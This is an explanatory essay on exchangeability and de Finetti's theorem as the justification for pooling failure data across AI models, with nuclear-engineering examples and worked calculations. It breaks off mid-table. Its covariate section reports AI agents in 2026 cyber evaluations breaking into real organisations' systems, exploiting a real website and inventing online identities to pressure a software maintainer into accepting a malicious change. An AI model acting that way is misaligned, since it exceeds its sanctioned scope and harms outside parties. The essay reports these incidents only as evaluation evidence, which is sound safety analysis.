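# Exchangeability as the justification for pooling failure data across systems

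## What pooling failure data means and why it needs a reason

Pooling failure data means estimating how often one system fails from the records of several systems instead of from its own record alone. Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear plants have long done this with pumps and valves, and people who test AI models now have to decide whether to do the same. Pooling helps because a system that seldom fails leaves few failures to count and a new system may have none, while similar systems have often run for longer or failed more.

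Pooling depends on a judgement that the other systems' records are evidence about the system in question. Analysts usually express this judgement as exchangeability, which means that swapping the systems' labels would not change the probability they assign to any set of results before seeing the data. Exchangeability doesn't require the systems to be identical or to fail equally often. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti connects it to the statistical models that analysts use for pooling.

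### Six models and ten failures

Suppose an analyst has to estimate how often a new AI model, the target system, fails. It had 0 failures in 1,000 test runs. Five related models had 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0 failures in 1,000 runs each. These counts are invented.

"Related" can mean several things here. A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces from the text it receives. Developers train a model by running it on a great many examples and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve the output. The first and longest stage of training uses general text and produces the base weights. A developer can then fine-tune a copy of the base weights by training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as computer code or polite answers to customers. Many fine-tuned models can start from the same base weights.

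Two models can also be related without sharing any weights if a developer trained them with the same recipe, meaning the same data, objectives and procedure. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Running one recipe twice from the beginning with different seeds gives two models with different weights.

### Counting failures the same way

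A failure is an event that meets a criterion the analyst has set, such as the model deleting a file its instructions told it to keep. Exposure is the number of runs, hours or demands in which the system could have failed. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Analysts cannot observe the true rate, so they estimate it from observed counts.

All the systems need one definition of failure and one way of counting runs, because otherwise differences in bookkeeping look like differences between systems. Suppose one team logs a failure for every file the model wrongly deletes, while another logs one failure for any run with a wrongful deletion. A run that wrongly deletes four files then counts as four failures in the first log and one in the second. Failures per run are also hard to compare when exposure differs, as when a run lasts ten minutes for one model and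 eight hours for another. Converting runs to hours fixes this only if failures build up with time, and some failures happen at the start of a run or not at all.

Nuclear engineers deal with this by keeping separate counts. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, estimate how often components fail in U.S. commercial nuclear plants. They distinguish a pump's failure to start from its failure to keep running, and they divide failures to keep running into those in the first hour and those after it. They give failure to start as a probability per demand (each time the plant calls on the pump) and failure to keep running as a rate per hour.

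If failures are rare and independent and occur at a constant rate of λ per run, the number of failures in n runs approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k failures is about e^(−λn) (λn)^k / k!.

### The target's record alone

Under no pooling, the analyst uses only the target's data. The estimate is 0/1,000, or 0, which is hard to believe as a prediction. Surgeons have had the same problem when reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that an event's absence from a series does not mean that it will never happen.

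A clean record supports an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is λ, the probability of a clean record is e^(−1,000λ), from the Poisson formula with k = 0. At a rate of 0.001 that is 37%, so a clean record would be unremarkable. At 0.005 it is under 1%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%. Solving e^(−1,000λ) = 0.05 gives 1,000λ = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 0.0030.

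Since the 3.0 does not depend on the number of runs, the same reasoning gives a bound of 3/n for any n failure-free runs, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues take the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommend it for n above 30. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, traces it to Louis in 1981 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, and describes it as very accurate for large n. With 30 failure-free runs, the exact bound is 0.095 and the rule gives 0.100. With 1,000, the two are the same to four decimal places.

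The target's own 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a model that never fails and also with one that fails three times in every thousand runs. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs.

### Six records treated as one

Complete pooling, at the other extreme, treats all six models as having a single failure rate. The analyst divides the total failures (10) by the total runs (6,000), which gives about 0.0017. By the same logic as before, the upper bound is the rate at which ten or fewer failures in 6,000 runs would have a probability of 5%. The expected number of failures at that rate is about 17.0, so the bound is 17.0/6,000, or about 0.0028.

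| Approach | Failures | Runs | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pooling | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| Complete pooling | 10 | 6,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0028 |

Pooling raised the estimate from zero to a credible value but hardly moved the bound. It increased the exposure sixfold, but the extra 5,000 runs included ten failures. The pooled bound is about as tight as the one the analyst would get from 1,060 failure-free runs of the target alone.

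The result depends heavily on what the other models did, though. If all five related models had finished with no failures, the pooled record would be 0 failures in 6,000 runs and the bound would drop to 0.0005, a sixth of the bound that the target's own record supports. The analyst would then be making a strong claim about the target, with five-sixths of the evidence coming from runs of other models.

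Complete pooling also gives the same estimate for every model in the group, including the one with the worst record. The model with 4 failures has an estimated rate of 0.0040 on its own record, with an upper bound of about 0.0092. Its developer could pool the six records and report an estimate of 0.0017 and a bound of 0.0028, using the same arithmetic that looked harmless for the target. If all six models have the same rate, the pooled estimate is right and the 4 failures were bad luck. If they don't, it understates the risk of the model that most needs attention.

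### Letting the rates differ

Most analysts would want something between the two extremes, and they usually use Bayesian methods to get it. These methods start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst thinks about the unknown rate before taking the system's own data into account. The posterior is that distribution updated with the data. To compute it, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability of the observed data at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to one.

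For example, suppose the target system's failure rate is either 0.001 or 0.003 per run, and the analyst thinks the two equally likely. The probability of 1,000 runs without a failure is 37% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher. If no failures occur, the posterior probability of the lower rate is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.05), or 88%.

Real rates can take any value, so the prior has to cover a continuous range, and its shape matters a lot when the data contain no failures. One option is a flat prior, which gives every rate equal weight and leads to a posterior with 95% of its probability below 0.0030, the same number as the rule of three. But a flat prior makes a rate of one failure in two runs as plausible beforehand as one in a thousand, and hardly anyone who had seen the related models would agree.

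Partial pooling takes the prior from the related systems. It treats each model's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, and the analyst estimates the centre and width of that distribution from the whole group's counts. The distribution serves as the prior for the target, and the target's 1,000 clean runs then lower the estimate, which ends up above the target's own observed rate of 0 and below the group's average. Statisticians call the pull from the target's own rate towards the group's average shrinkage.

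How strong the pull should be depends mostly on how much the true rates differ between systems. If they hardly differ, partial pooling gives nearly the same answer as complete pooling. If they differ by factors of a hundred, the related models provide little information about the target, and the answer is close to no pooling. The target's own exposure also matters, because after 100,000 runs its record would far outweigh anything the other five models could add. Calculating the strength of the pull requires a model of how the rates vary, and ten failures across six models are too few to estimate that variation very well.

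### An old practice in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before there were AI models to test. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a reactor accident by identifying the events that could start one and the component failures that would then have to follow. The calculation requires a rate or probability for each of those failures. *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) gives guidance on both plant-specific estimates, which describe one plant, and generic estimates, which describe plants of its kind. A single plant has a limited number of pumps of a given type and they rarely fail, so its own record, like the target model's, often contains few failures.

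The U.S. regulator has responded by combining data from many plants, and Germany has a reliability database that does the same. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) gives averages for the whole U.S. commercial fleet, and the 2021 report is its third update. The results are probability distributions, gamma for rates and beta for the probability of failing on demand. Ma and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these distributions in its day-to-day risk models, including when it checks the risk analyses that plant operators submit to support licence changes. Pooled failure data therefore directly affects decisions about individual plants.

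The engineers who produce these averages pool data selectively. They make separate estimates for motor-driven pumps that stand idle until an emergency and for pumps that run routinely. For some events that can start an accident, such as general transients (disturbances to the plant's normal operation), they give boiling-water and pressurised-water reactors separate rates. For loss of offsite power, they use one rate for the whole industry.

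Analysts also have to decide how far back to go. The original study typically used data from 1998 to 2002, and the next two updates kept the 1998 start but extended the end to 2010 and then 2015. The latest moved the window to 2006–2020. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, the web page that accompanies these reports, explains that performance had kept improving and that the most recent 15 years would reflect current plants while still providing sufficient data. For many of the accident-starting events, however, 15 years was too short, so the analysts went back further. Older records add exposure but come from plants that performed worse than today's, so the analyst has to weigh quantity against relevance, and the counts alone don't determine the cutoff.

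### What the counts leave open

The invented example has the same gap. The six counts fit a single common rate quite well. A model with a true rate of 0.0017 would get through 1,000 runs without a failure about 19% of the time and would fail four or more times about 9% of the time, so in a group of six it isn't unusual for one or two models to have no failures and another to have four. But the counts fit just as well if three models fail at a rate of 0.003 and the other three, including the target, at 0.0005. In the first case the target is an ordinary model that got lucky, while in the second it is a good one and its relatives' failures are mostly irrelevant.

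More runs of the related models would help to tell those descriptions apart, but they would not show which kind of model the target is. The arithmetic also can't show whether the five related models belong in the calculation. If the five records came from lifts in an office building, with 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0 breakdowns in 1,000 trips each, complete pooling would still give 10/6,000 and a bound of 0.0028. Anyone would reject that result because they know what lifts and language models are. To accept the result for five related models, the analyst likewise needs a reason, apart from the counts, to treat one system's failures as evidence about another.

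## De Finetti's theorem and what a judgement of exchangeability commits you to

If we use the records of related models as evidence about the target, we are judging that the models are alike in some way that matters for failure. Exchangeability makes that judgement precise. It can apply to whole systems or, more simply, to the runs of one system.

### Three runs of one model

If 1 marks a run that fails and 0 a run that doesn't, three runs can produce eight records, from 000 to 111. An analyst who judges the runs exchangeable gives equal probability to records that differ only in order, which here means records with the same number of failures. So 100, 010 and 001 are equally probable, and so are 110, 101 and 011.

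Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, under which the result of one run would never change the probability of failure in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails either on 10% of runs or on 50%, and that the analyst thinks the two equally likely. The probability of a failure followed by two successes is half of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 plus half of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.103. Putting the failure second or third only changes the order of the multiplication, so the runs are exchangeable. They aren't independent, because a failure on the first run makes the higher rate more likely and so raises the probability that the second run fails from 30% to 43%. Had the analyst judged the runs independent, with a 30% chance of failure each time, a hundred failures in a row would have left the forecast for the next run at 30%. Learning about future runs from past ones requires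 some dependence between them, which exchangeability allows.

Exchangeable outcomes can also be negatively correlated. *Exchangeability and hierarchical models*, lecture notes on Bayesian statistics, gives the example of dealing five cards from a pack without putting any back. Any order of the same five cards is equally likely, but an ace on the first draw lowers the chance of an ace on the second from 4 in 52 to 3 in 51.

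Some runs are not exchangeable. If an AI agent works on the same files in every run, and a failure leaves a damaged file that makes the next run more likely to fail, failures will cluster and the sequence 110 will be more probable than 101. Runs of a system that wears out or improves with time are not exchangeable either.

Judging runs exchangeable also commits the analyst in advance to ignoring their order. Suppose a model fails in its first five runs and then completes fifteen without a failure. Most people would suspect that somebody had fixed something. An analyst who has judged the runs exchangeable has to make the same forecast for run 21 as if the five failures had been scattered through the twenty runs. To be free to react to such a pattern, the analyst has to allow for such a change in the probability model from the start, or be ready to drop that model when the pattern appears.

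### A hidden rate

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved in the 1930s that exchangeable runs always have the structure of the example with two possible rates. (Haag seems to have discussed infinite sequences of exchangeable events earlier, according to Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, but de Finetti came to them independently.) The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of runs, any finite number of which are exchangeable. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state it, there is then exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 for which the probability of any particular record of n runs with k failures is

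∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dμ(p).

The expression p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) is the probability of that record if the runs are independent and each fails with probability p. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of p, weighted by the mixing distribution μ. In the example above, μ puts half its weight on 0.1 and half on 0.5, so the integral is the two-term sum that gave 0.103.

Bayesian analyses usually begin by assuming that a system has a constant failure rate and choosing a prior for it. De Finetti's theorem derives both the rate and the prior from a judgement about observable records. An analyst who judges an infinite sequence of runs exchangeable has to reason as if the runs were independent given a fixed failure rate, with μ as the prior for that rate.

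To see why, suppose that K of N runs fail. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of the K failures equally probable, so looking at the first few runs is like drawing a few balls at random, without replacement, from an urn of N balls, K of them marked. If 3 of 10 balls are marked, the chance that the first two drawn are both marked is 3/10 × 2/9, or 0.067, compared with 0.09 if the first ball is put back before the second is drawn. If 300 of 1,000 are marked, the two chances are 0.0898 and 0.09. As the urn grows, removing a few balls hardly changes the proportion marked, and the draws behave as if they were independent, each with probability K/N of being marked. The analyst doesn't know K/N and has to average over its possible values. As N grows without limit, the distribution of K/N tends to μ.

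### From runs to systems

Pooling applies the same argument to systems, each of which has a failure rate instead of a pass or a fail. The theorem still holds, because Hewitt and Savage extended it well beyond two-valued results. Each ball in the urn now carries the failure rate of one system, and the whole collection of rates takes the place of K/N. If the rates in an infinite sequence of systems are exchangeable, the analyst has to treat them as independent draws from a single unknown distribution, G.

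Statisticians call the result a hierarchical model. Suppose systems 1 to m had k₁ to k_m failures. The probability of those counts is

∫ ∏ᵢ [ ∫ P(kᵢ | λᵢ) dG(λᵢ) ] dμ(G).

Working from the inside out, P(kᵢ | λᵢ) is the chance of system i's count at a particular rate, for which the Poisson formula will often do. The inner integral averages that chance over the rates in G. The product combines the systems, which are independent once G is known, and the outer integral averages over the analyst's uncertainty about G. (An analyst who would swap models only within groups, such as those made from the same base weights, is judging them partially exchangeable and needs a further level.)

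Rates can be exchangeable and still very unequal. The lecture notes apply the model to ten power-plant pumps from a 1993 paper by George and colleagues, and call it natural to treat the ten failure rates as exchangeable. One pump failed 5 times in 94,500 hours and another 22 times in 10,500 hours, so their observed rates differ by a factor of about 40. The rates can still be judged exchangeable because the judgement concerns what the analyst knew before seeing the counts. It requires only that the analyst had no reason to expect the high rate from one pump rather than another.

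Judging the runs themselves exchangeable, whichever model they came from, is a much stronger step. An analyst who did this with the six invented records would treat all 6,000 runs as one sequence, and the theorem would then give a single rate for all of them, which is complete pooling. Suppose instead that each model's rate is 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, independently of the other models' rates. Two runs of the same model then both fail with probability 0.13, while runs of two different models both fail with probability 0.09. Exchangeability across models requires these two probabilities to be equal, so a model that has just failed would be no more likely to fail next than one that hasn't.

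In that last example, the related model also provides no evidence about the other. The analyst already knows G (half the weight at 0.1 and half at 0.5), so a failure by one model leaves the forecast for the other at 0.3. Records from related systems help with the target only by reducing uncertainty about G. Each system supplies one draw from G, which the analyst sees only through that system's count. Running each of the five related models a million times would establish their rates almost exactly but still provide only five draws.

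### A hidden defect

Analysts who agree that the systems are exchangeable can still make quite different forecasts. Suppose a developer makes many derivatives from one set of base weights and tests each one once. The numbers are again invented. The base model has a hidden defect with probability 0.1. If it does, each derivative fails its test with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If it doesn't, no derivative fails. Since each derivative has one test, the derivatives correspond to the runs in the theorem, and the mixing distribution puts weight 0.9 on a failure rate of 0 and weight 0.1 on a failure rate of 0.3.

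Before any tests, the chance that a derivative fails is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. One failure proves that the defect exists, so the chance that the next derivative fails rises to 0.3. Passes lower the chance more gradually. If the base were defective, the first ten derivatives would all pass with probability 0.7^10, about 0.028. After ten passes, the probability of a defect is therefore (0.1 × 0.028)/(0.1 × 0.028 + 0.9), or about 0.003, and the chance that the next derivative fails is about 0.0009.

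A second analyst agrees that the results are exchangeable but thinks a defect could be mild or severe, so they spread the mixing distribution over all rates between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution with parameters a = 0.078 and b = 2.51 does this, with the same mean as before, 0.03, and the same correlation between the results of any two derivatives, 0.28. After s failures and f passes, the analyst's forecast probability that the next derivative fails is (a + s)/(a + b + s + f).

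| Results so far | Chance of failure, hidden defect | Chance of failure, Beta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 failure | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 failures | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 10 passes | 0.0009 | 0.006 |
| 1 failure and 10 passes | 0.3 | 0.08 |

The two analysts' forecasts must agree before any tests and after one failure, because the mean and the correlation determine them. After ten passes, the second analyst's forecast is more than six times the first's. After one failure and ten passes, the first analyst's forecast is still 0.3, since only a defective base can produce a failure, while the second's has dropped to 0.08.

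The results do little to decide between the two analysts, because ten passes had a probability of 90% on the first analyst's assumptions and 87% on the second's. Testing many more derivatives would pin down the failure rate in this family. A rate of 0.12 would rule out the first analyst's model, which allows only 0 and 0.3. But a rate very close to 0 would fit both models, and it would still be a single draw from the mixing distribution. To learn what other rates were possible, the analysts would need results from other base models or some knowledge of how such defects arise.

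Exchangeability therefore does not fix the mixing distribution. According to the lecture notes, de Finetti's theorems justify having a prior but are of little practical use in determining its form. Analysts have to choose the distribution, and any hyperprior on its parameters, on separate grounds. When failures are rare, this choice matters most when the test results are most favourable, with many related systems having passed and none having failed.

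### When exactly one of two systems must fail

The theorem assumes an infinite sequence, but analysts have finite sets, such as six models or ten pumps, and for these exchangeability doesn't guarantee a mixture. Suppose two models play a game against each other and the loser counts as having failed. If the analyst has no reason to favour either, the records 10 and 01 each have probability 1/2, and swapping the labels changes nothing. A mixture would have to give probability 0 to both models failing, so the average of p² would be 0 and p would certainly be 0. It would also have to give probability 0 to neither failing, so p would certainly be 1. Gavalakis and colleagues credit this counterexample to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

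Kerns and Székely show that, in general, the covariance between two systems' results in a mixture equals the variance of p, so it cannot be negative. One system's failure can therefore raise the probability of another's or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. In the game, one model's failure guarantees that the other succeeds, so a mixture cannot describe the game.

Kerns and Székely also prove that every finite exchangeable set can be represented exactly as a mixture if some of the weights may be negative. For the game, the weights are 2 on p = 1/2 and −1/2 on each of p = 0 and p = 1, which add up to 1 and give the right probability for each of the four records. Negative weights are useful in calculations, and Kerns and Székely argue that posteriors computed from signed priors still converge on the true value under the usual conditions. But nobody can hold a degree of belief of −1/2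 that a system never fails.

A situation like the game arises whenever an evaluator fixes the number of failures in advance, as a benchmark might by counting the bottom half of a group as failures. An analyst who knows that exactly three of six models will fail, but not which three, judges them exchangeable. The closest mixture has p = 1/2 and gives exactly three failures a probability of only 20/64, or 31%, although the analyst is certain of that outcome.

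### What the finite version shows about six models

*Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) shows that the distribution of k quantities taken from a larger exchangeable set of n is within 2ck/n of the nearest mixture, where c is the number of values each quantity can take. For pass/fail data, c is 2, so the bound is 4k/n. The proof compares drawing balls from an urn with and without replacement, as in the sketch above.

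What the number means depends on how one measures distance. Gavalakis and colleagues define it as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and Kerns and Székely use the same scale, on which no two distributions can be more than 2 apart. If the six models are the whole set, k and n are both 6 and the bound is 4. That is twice the largest possible distance, so it excludes nothing. (Some authors leave out the factor of two, which makes the largest distance 1. The bound then halves as well, to 2, and is just as empty.)

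Failure rates can take any value, and for such quantities Diaconis and Freedman give a bound of k(k − 1)/n, which is 5 for six systems out of six. Kerns and Székely quote a sharper bound, 2(1 − n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)/n^k), but for six out of six it is 1.97, hardly better than 2.

The bounds become useful when the systems at hand are a small part of a larger exchangeable set. If the six models belonged to an exchangeable set of 240, the pass/fail bound would be 24/240, or 0.1, and the nearest mixture would give every event a probability within 0.05 of the analyst's own. For rates, the same accuracy would require a set of 300.

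### Extendibility

A finite set of results is extendible if it could be part of a larger exchangeable set, and de Finetti's theorem holds for it exactly when the larger set could be of any size. The two results of a game between two models cannot be extended even to three. They always differ, so exchangeability would require every pair among the three to differ, but at least two of any three pass/fail results must be the same.

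Kerns and Székely give a general limit based on correlation. If N results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ). A variance can't be negative, so ρ can't be below −1/(N − 1). A correlation of −0.01, which few analysts would notice in data, limits the set to about 100 systems, and an infinite set allows no negative correlation.

Whether an analyst's judgement about six AI models is extendible depends on what they would think about models that don't exist yet. A developer could fine-tune another copy of the same base weights next week. If the analyst would be as willing to swap labels with that model as among the six, and with the one after it, and so on, the judgement is extendible. The extra models never have to be built, as long as the analyst's probabilities for the six would be the same if the six were the start of a much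 longer exchangeable list.

An exchangeable distribution over failures can be extended for ever only if it rules out negative correlation. For models with a common base or a common recipe, this is easy to defend unless the definition of failure puts the models in competition, because shared origins usually make failures go together. *deFinetti's Theorem Part II*, a blog post on the finite theorem, describes a calculation that makes the condition look more demanding. The fraction of exchangeable distributions over n results that can be extended for ever falls towards zero very quickly as n grows. But the calculation counts every possible distribution alike, including those in which exactly half the systems must fail, so it's no guide to what analysts believe about failure records.

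Most analysts write down the hierarchical model directly. That is reasonable, but it requires them to assume more than that the labels can be swapped.

### Personal judgement or claim about the world

De Finetti regarded probabilities as one person's degrees of belief and famously remarked that probability does not exist. His theorem supports that position by showing how someone who doesn't believe in an objective failure rate can still reason as if there were one. On his view, exchangeability describes the analyst's own expectations, so two analysts with different information about the same six models can disagree about it without either being wrong.

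Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick (1979) shared that view of probability but wanted to apply it. Their report *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, which the *Annals of Statistics* published in 1981, defines probability as the number that a person, called "You", would attach to an event given some information. It treats inference as a step from data on a set of units to one further unit. This step is legitimate if the further unit is exchangeable with the others. With many units, the probability that a pass/fail event will happen in the new one is then its frequency so far. Their definition also makes units exchangeable *in* a stated quantity, so six models could be exchangeable in how often they delete the wrong file but not in how often they reveal a password.

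Lindley and Novick compare exchangeability with R. A. Fisher's idea of a population, in which probability is a limiting frequency in a group with no distinguishable subgroups. They consider the two ideas close but prefer exchangeability because it applies to individual units. Adding one unit that doesn't belong to an infinite population leaves the limiting frequency unchanged but destroys exchangeability. This difference matters when estimating the failure rate of one particular system.

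Lindley and Novick's best-known example draws different advice from the same counts. Forty patients received a treatment and half recovered, while 40% of another forty recovered without it. Yet among both the men and the women, the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher without treatment. The treated group consisted mostly of men, who recovered more often with or without treatment. For a new patient of unknown sex, Lindley and Novick conclude that it is better not to treat. They then relabel the numbers, replacing treatment and no treatment with white and black varieties of a plant, recovery with a high yield, and sex with whether the plant grew tall or short. Now the white variety, which corresponds to the treatment, seems the better one to plant. A natural explanation is that the variety may determine the plant's height, whereas the treatment can't determine the patient's sex. Since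 the table is the same in both cases, the justification for the different advice must come from knowledge about patients and plants.

Classically minded statisticians have often objected that exchangeability is false. When Lindley and Adrian Smith presented a hierarchical analysis in 1972, Oscar Kempthorne asked whether an exchangeable prior was realistic for schools, since records showed that schools differed widely and that students from different backgrounds performed differently. Differences between schools are not a problem, because the hierarchical model lets each school have its own value. The real difficulty is that the records show which schools can be expected to do better. The usual reply is to put that information into the model and judge the schools exchangeable after allowing for it.

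This reply treats exchangeability as a property of the model. If nothing in the model distinguishes the systems, symmetry requires treating them alike, and an analyst who dislikes the result can add a distinguishing feature. But leaving out a feature means assuming that its effect is exactly zero, which is hardly ever true, and any two systems differ in something. Calling the assumption mathematical does not make it harmless. The analyst has to argue either that the omitted features make little difference to failure, which is a claim about the systems, or that nobody knows which systems they make more likely to fail.

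Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, regard judgements of similarity as more basic than probability and as present in all statistical work, including analyses in which a probability model is missing or artificial. They therefore define exchangeability for plain description too, without a prior, and ask how far data can support it when the aim is to infer or predict. They write that beyond what the data can support, analysts rely on "pure faith".

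For the six invented records, that point comes early. Counts from the five related models could show that their failure rates vary widely, or that newer models fail less often, but they could not show whether the target belongs with them.

An awkward consequence of the personal reading is that knowing less makes it easier to judge systems exchangeable. An analyst who hasn't asked what data the developer used to fine-tune the target can honestly call all six models exchangeable, while a colleague who knows that only the target's data included computer code may be unable to. De Finetti's view gives no ground for calling the first analyst incoherent. But people who rely on the estimate care whether the target fails, and its failures depend on the training data whether or not the analyst has asked about it. They can reasonably expect the analyst to find out the facts that are easy to obtain before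 making the judgement, and to list those that could distinguish the target from the other five models.

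## Listing the known differences between systems and allowing for them

To find the known differences between systems, an analyst can forecast how many failures each system will have in its next 1,000 runs, using everything known about the systems except their failure counts. The analyst then swaps the forecasts for two systems and checks whether they still look right. If they do, the analyst has no reason to distinguish the two systems. If they don't, the analyst should record the reason as a covariate, a feature recorded for every system and used to predict its failure rate.

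The analyst can look for relevant differences by swapping the names of two models and checking whether the forecast still seems right. Suppose the analyst expects two failures from model A and six from model B, because B can run commands on a computer and A can only write text. Swapping the names assigns the forecast of two failures to the model that can run commands, which is wrong, so command access becomes a covariate. The analyst records whether each model has command access and repeats the test among models with the same access. With six models, there are at most 15 pairs to test. Any reordering of models with the same access can be made through a series of swaps, so if every pair passes, the analyst doesn't need to test other reorderings.

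The test also applies to joint forecasts for several systems. An analyst may expect two failures from each of A, B and C but know that A and B started from the same base weights. A failure in A would then raise the forecast for B more than the forecast for C, so swapping B and C would change the joint forecast. A single covariate column can't represent this shared ancestry, so the analyst needs groups within groups.

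Many known differences between systems are compatible with exchangeability. A different random seed is one example, because nobody can say in advance which seed will lead to more failures.

Hiding the counts is hard because most analysts have already seen them. An analyst who knows that one model failed four times will easily find something odd about it. The analyst can reduce this problem by listing the covariates before opening the logs, or by giving the test to a colleague who hasn't seen the counts.

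### Seven features of AI models

For AI models, the features most likely to change a forecast are capability, tool access, autonomy, safety training, safeguards, evaluation method and release order. Cybersecurity tests in 2026 provided evidence about most of them. In a common type of test, capture the flag, a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes something similar at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models.

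Capability, meaning how well a model does difficult tasks, can raise or lower the failure rate, depending on what the analyst counts as a failure. A more capable model will probably delete fewer files by accident, but it can also carry out attacks that a weaker one would bungle.

Tool access can determine whether a failure is possible. In AISI's test, one agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. An agent without an internet connection could not have done this, so its rate for this kind of failure would be zero whatever its tendencies. An agent's actual access sometimes differs from its intended access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic's models had it because of a misconfiguration.

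Autonomy is how much a model does between checks by a person. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic (2026) reports that each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work without any human turns. Autonomy therefore also affects how much exposure one run represents.

Safety training changes the model's weights, while safeguards are separate software that monitors or blocks what the model does. Analysts have to record the two separately because testers often switch the safeguards off to measure what a model can do. The models in Anthropic's incidents had their safety training but not the usual safeguards. Anthropic later checked its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) on one released model would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. So a record from tests without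 safeguards probably overstates the failure rate of the product customers use.

Even the developer can be wrong about whether safeguards were on. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where it collected human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people produced the 133 million unfiltered exchanges, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. An analyst who recorded these models as having safeguards on would have had the wrong covariate for all those exchanges and no record of the failures in them.

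Evaluation method covers the instructions, the test environment and the scoring. When Anthropic restarted one model, Claude Opus 4.7, from points partway through its original runs and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The environment can also link otherwise unrelated models. The security firm Irregular worked with Anthropic on the evaluations involved in Anthropic's incidents. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Irregular was also involved in an evaluation in which a misconfiguration let OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reach the internet and exploit a real website. A table that lists developer and base weights but not test environment would miss this link.

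Release order stands in for changes that the analyst can't see directly, such as a developer's revisions to its training data.

### Exchangeable after allowing for the differences

Systems are conditionally exchangeable if swapping labels between systems with the same values of the stated covariates changes no forecast. The simplest way to use this judgement is to pool data only from systems whose values match.

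Consider again the six invented models, where the target had no failures in 1,000 runs and the others had 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0. Suppose the models with 2, 3 and 4 failures could run commands and the models with 1 and 0 could not. If the target can't run commands either, its group has 1 failure in 3,000 runs. Assuming one rate within the group, the estimated rate is 0.0003 and the 95% upper bound is 0.0016. If the target can run commands, its group has 9 failures in 4,000 runs, and the estimate and bound become 0.0023 and 0.0039. Complete pooling gave an estimate of 0.0017 and a bound of 0.0028 in either case.

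Exact matching soon runs out of systems. Seven yes-or-no covariates have 128 possible combinations, so six models will rarely share one. Analysts therefore usually fit a regression:

log(rate) = b0 + b·x + u

Here x lists a system's covariate values, b lists one coefficient for each covariate, and b·x means b1x1 + b2x2 + …. The logarithm keeps every predicted rate above zero and makes the effects multiply. If x1 is 1 for models that can run commands and 0 for the rest, a coefficient of 1.5 means that command access multiplies the failure rate by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The constant b0 is the log rate of a typical system whose covariates are all zero.

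The last term, u, is the difference between a system's actual log rate and the log rate its covariates predict. A system with u = 0.4 fails about 1.5 times as often as predicted. The analyst now has to judge exchangeability only for the u's, and can repeat the label-swap test by asking whether there is any reason to expect model A, more than model B, to do worse than its covariates predict. If not, the extended form of de Finetti's theorem lets the analyst treat the u's as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The spread that matters for pooling is now σ, the variation between systems that the covariates don't explain. If σ is 1, about a third of systems have rates that differ from the predicted rate by more than a factor of 2.7.

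Regression makes better use of a small number of systems than matching does because it assumes more. In its basic form, it assumes that each covariate multiplies the failure rate by the same factor whatever the values of the others. That is doubtful for tools and safeguards, for example, because a filter that blocks attacks over the internet makes no difference to a model with no internet connection. The analyst can add an interaction term for the two, but then has to estimate another coefficient from the same few systems.

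### Better in both settings and worse overall

Covariates matter even if the analyst only wants to rank two models. Suppose a tester runs models P and Q 1,000 times each, sometimes with tools and sometimes without.

| Setting | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With tools | 8 failures in 100 runs (8%) | 54 in 900 (6%) |
| Without tools | 18 in 900 (2%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| All runs | 26 in 1,000 (2.6%) | 55 in 1,000 (5.5%) |

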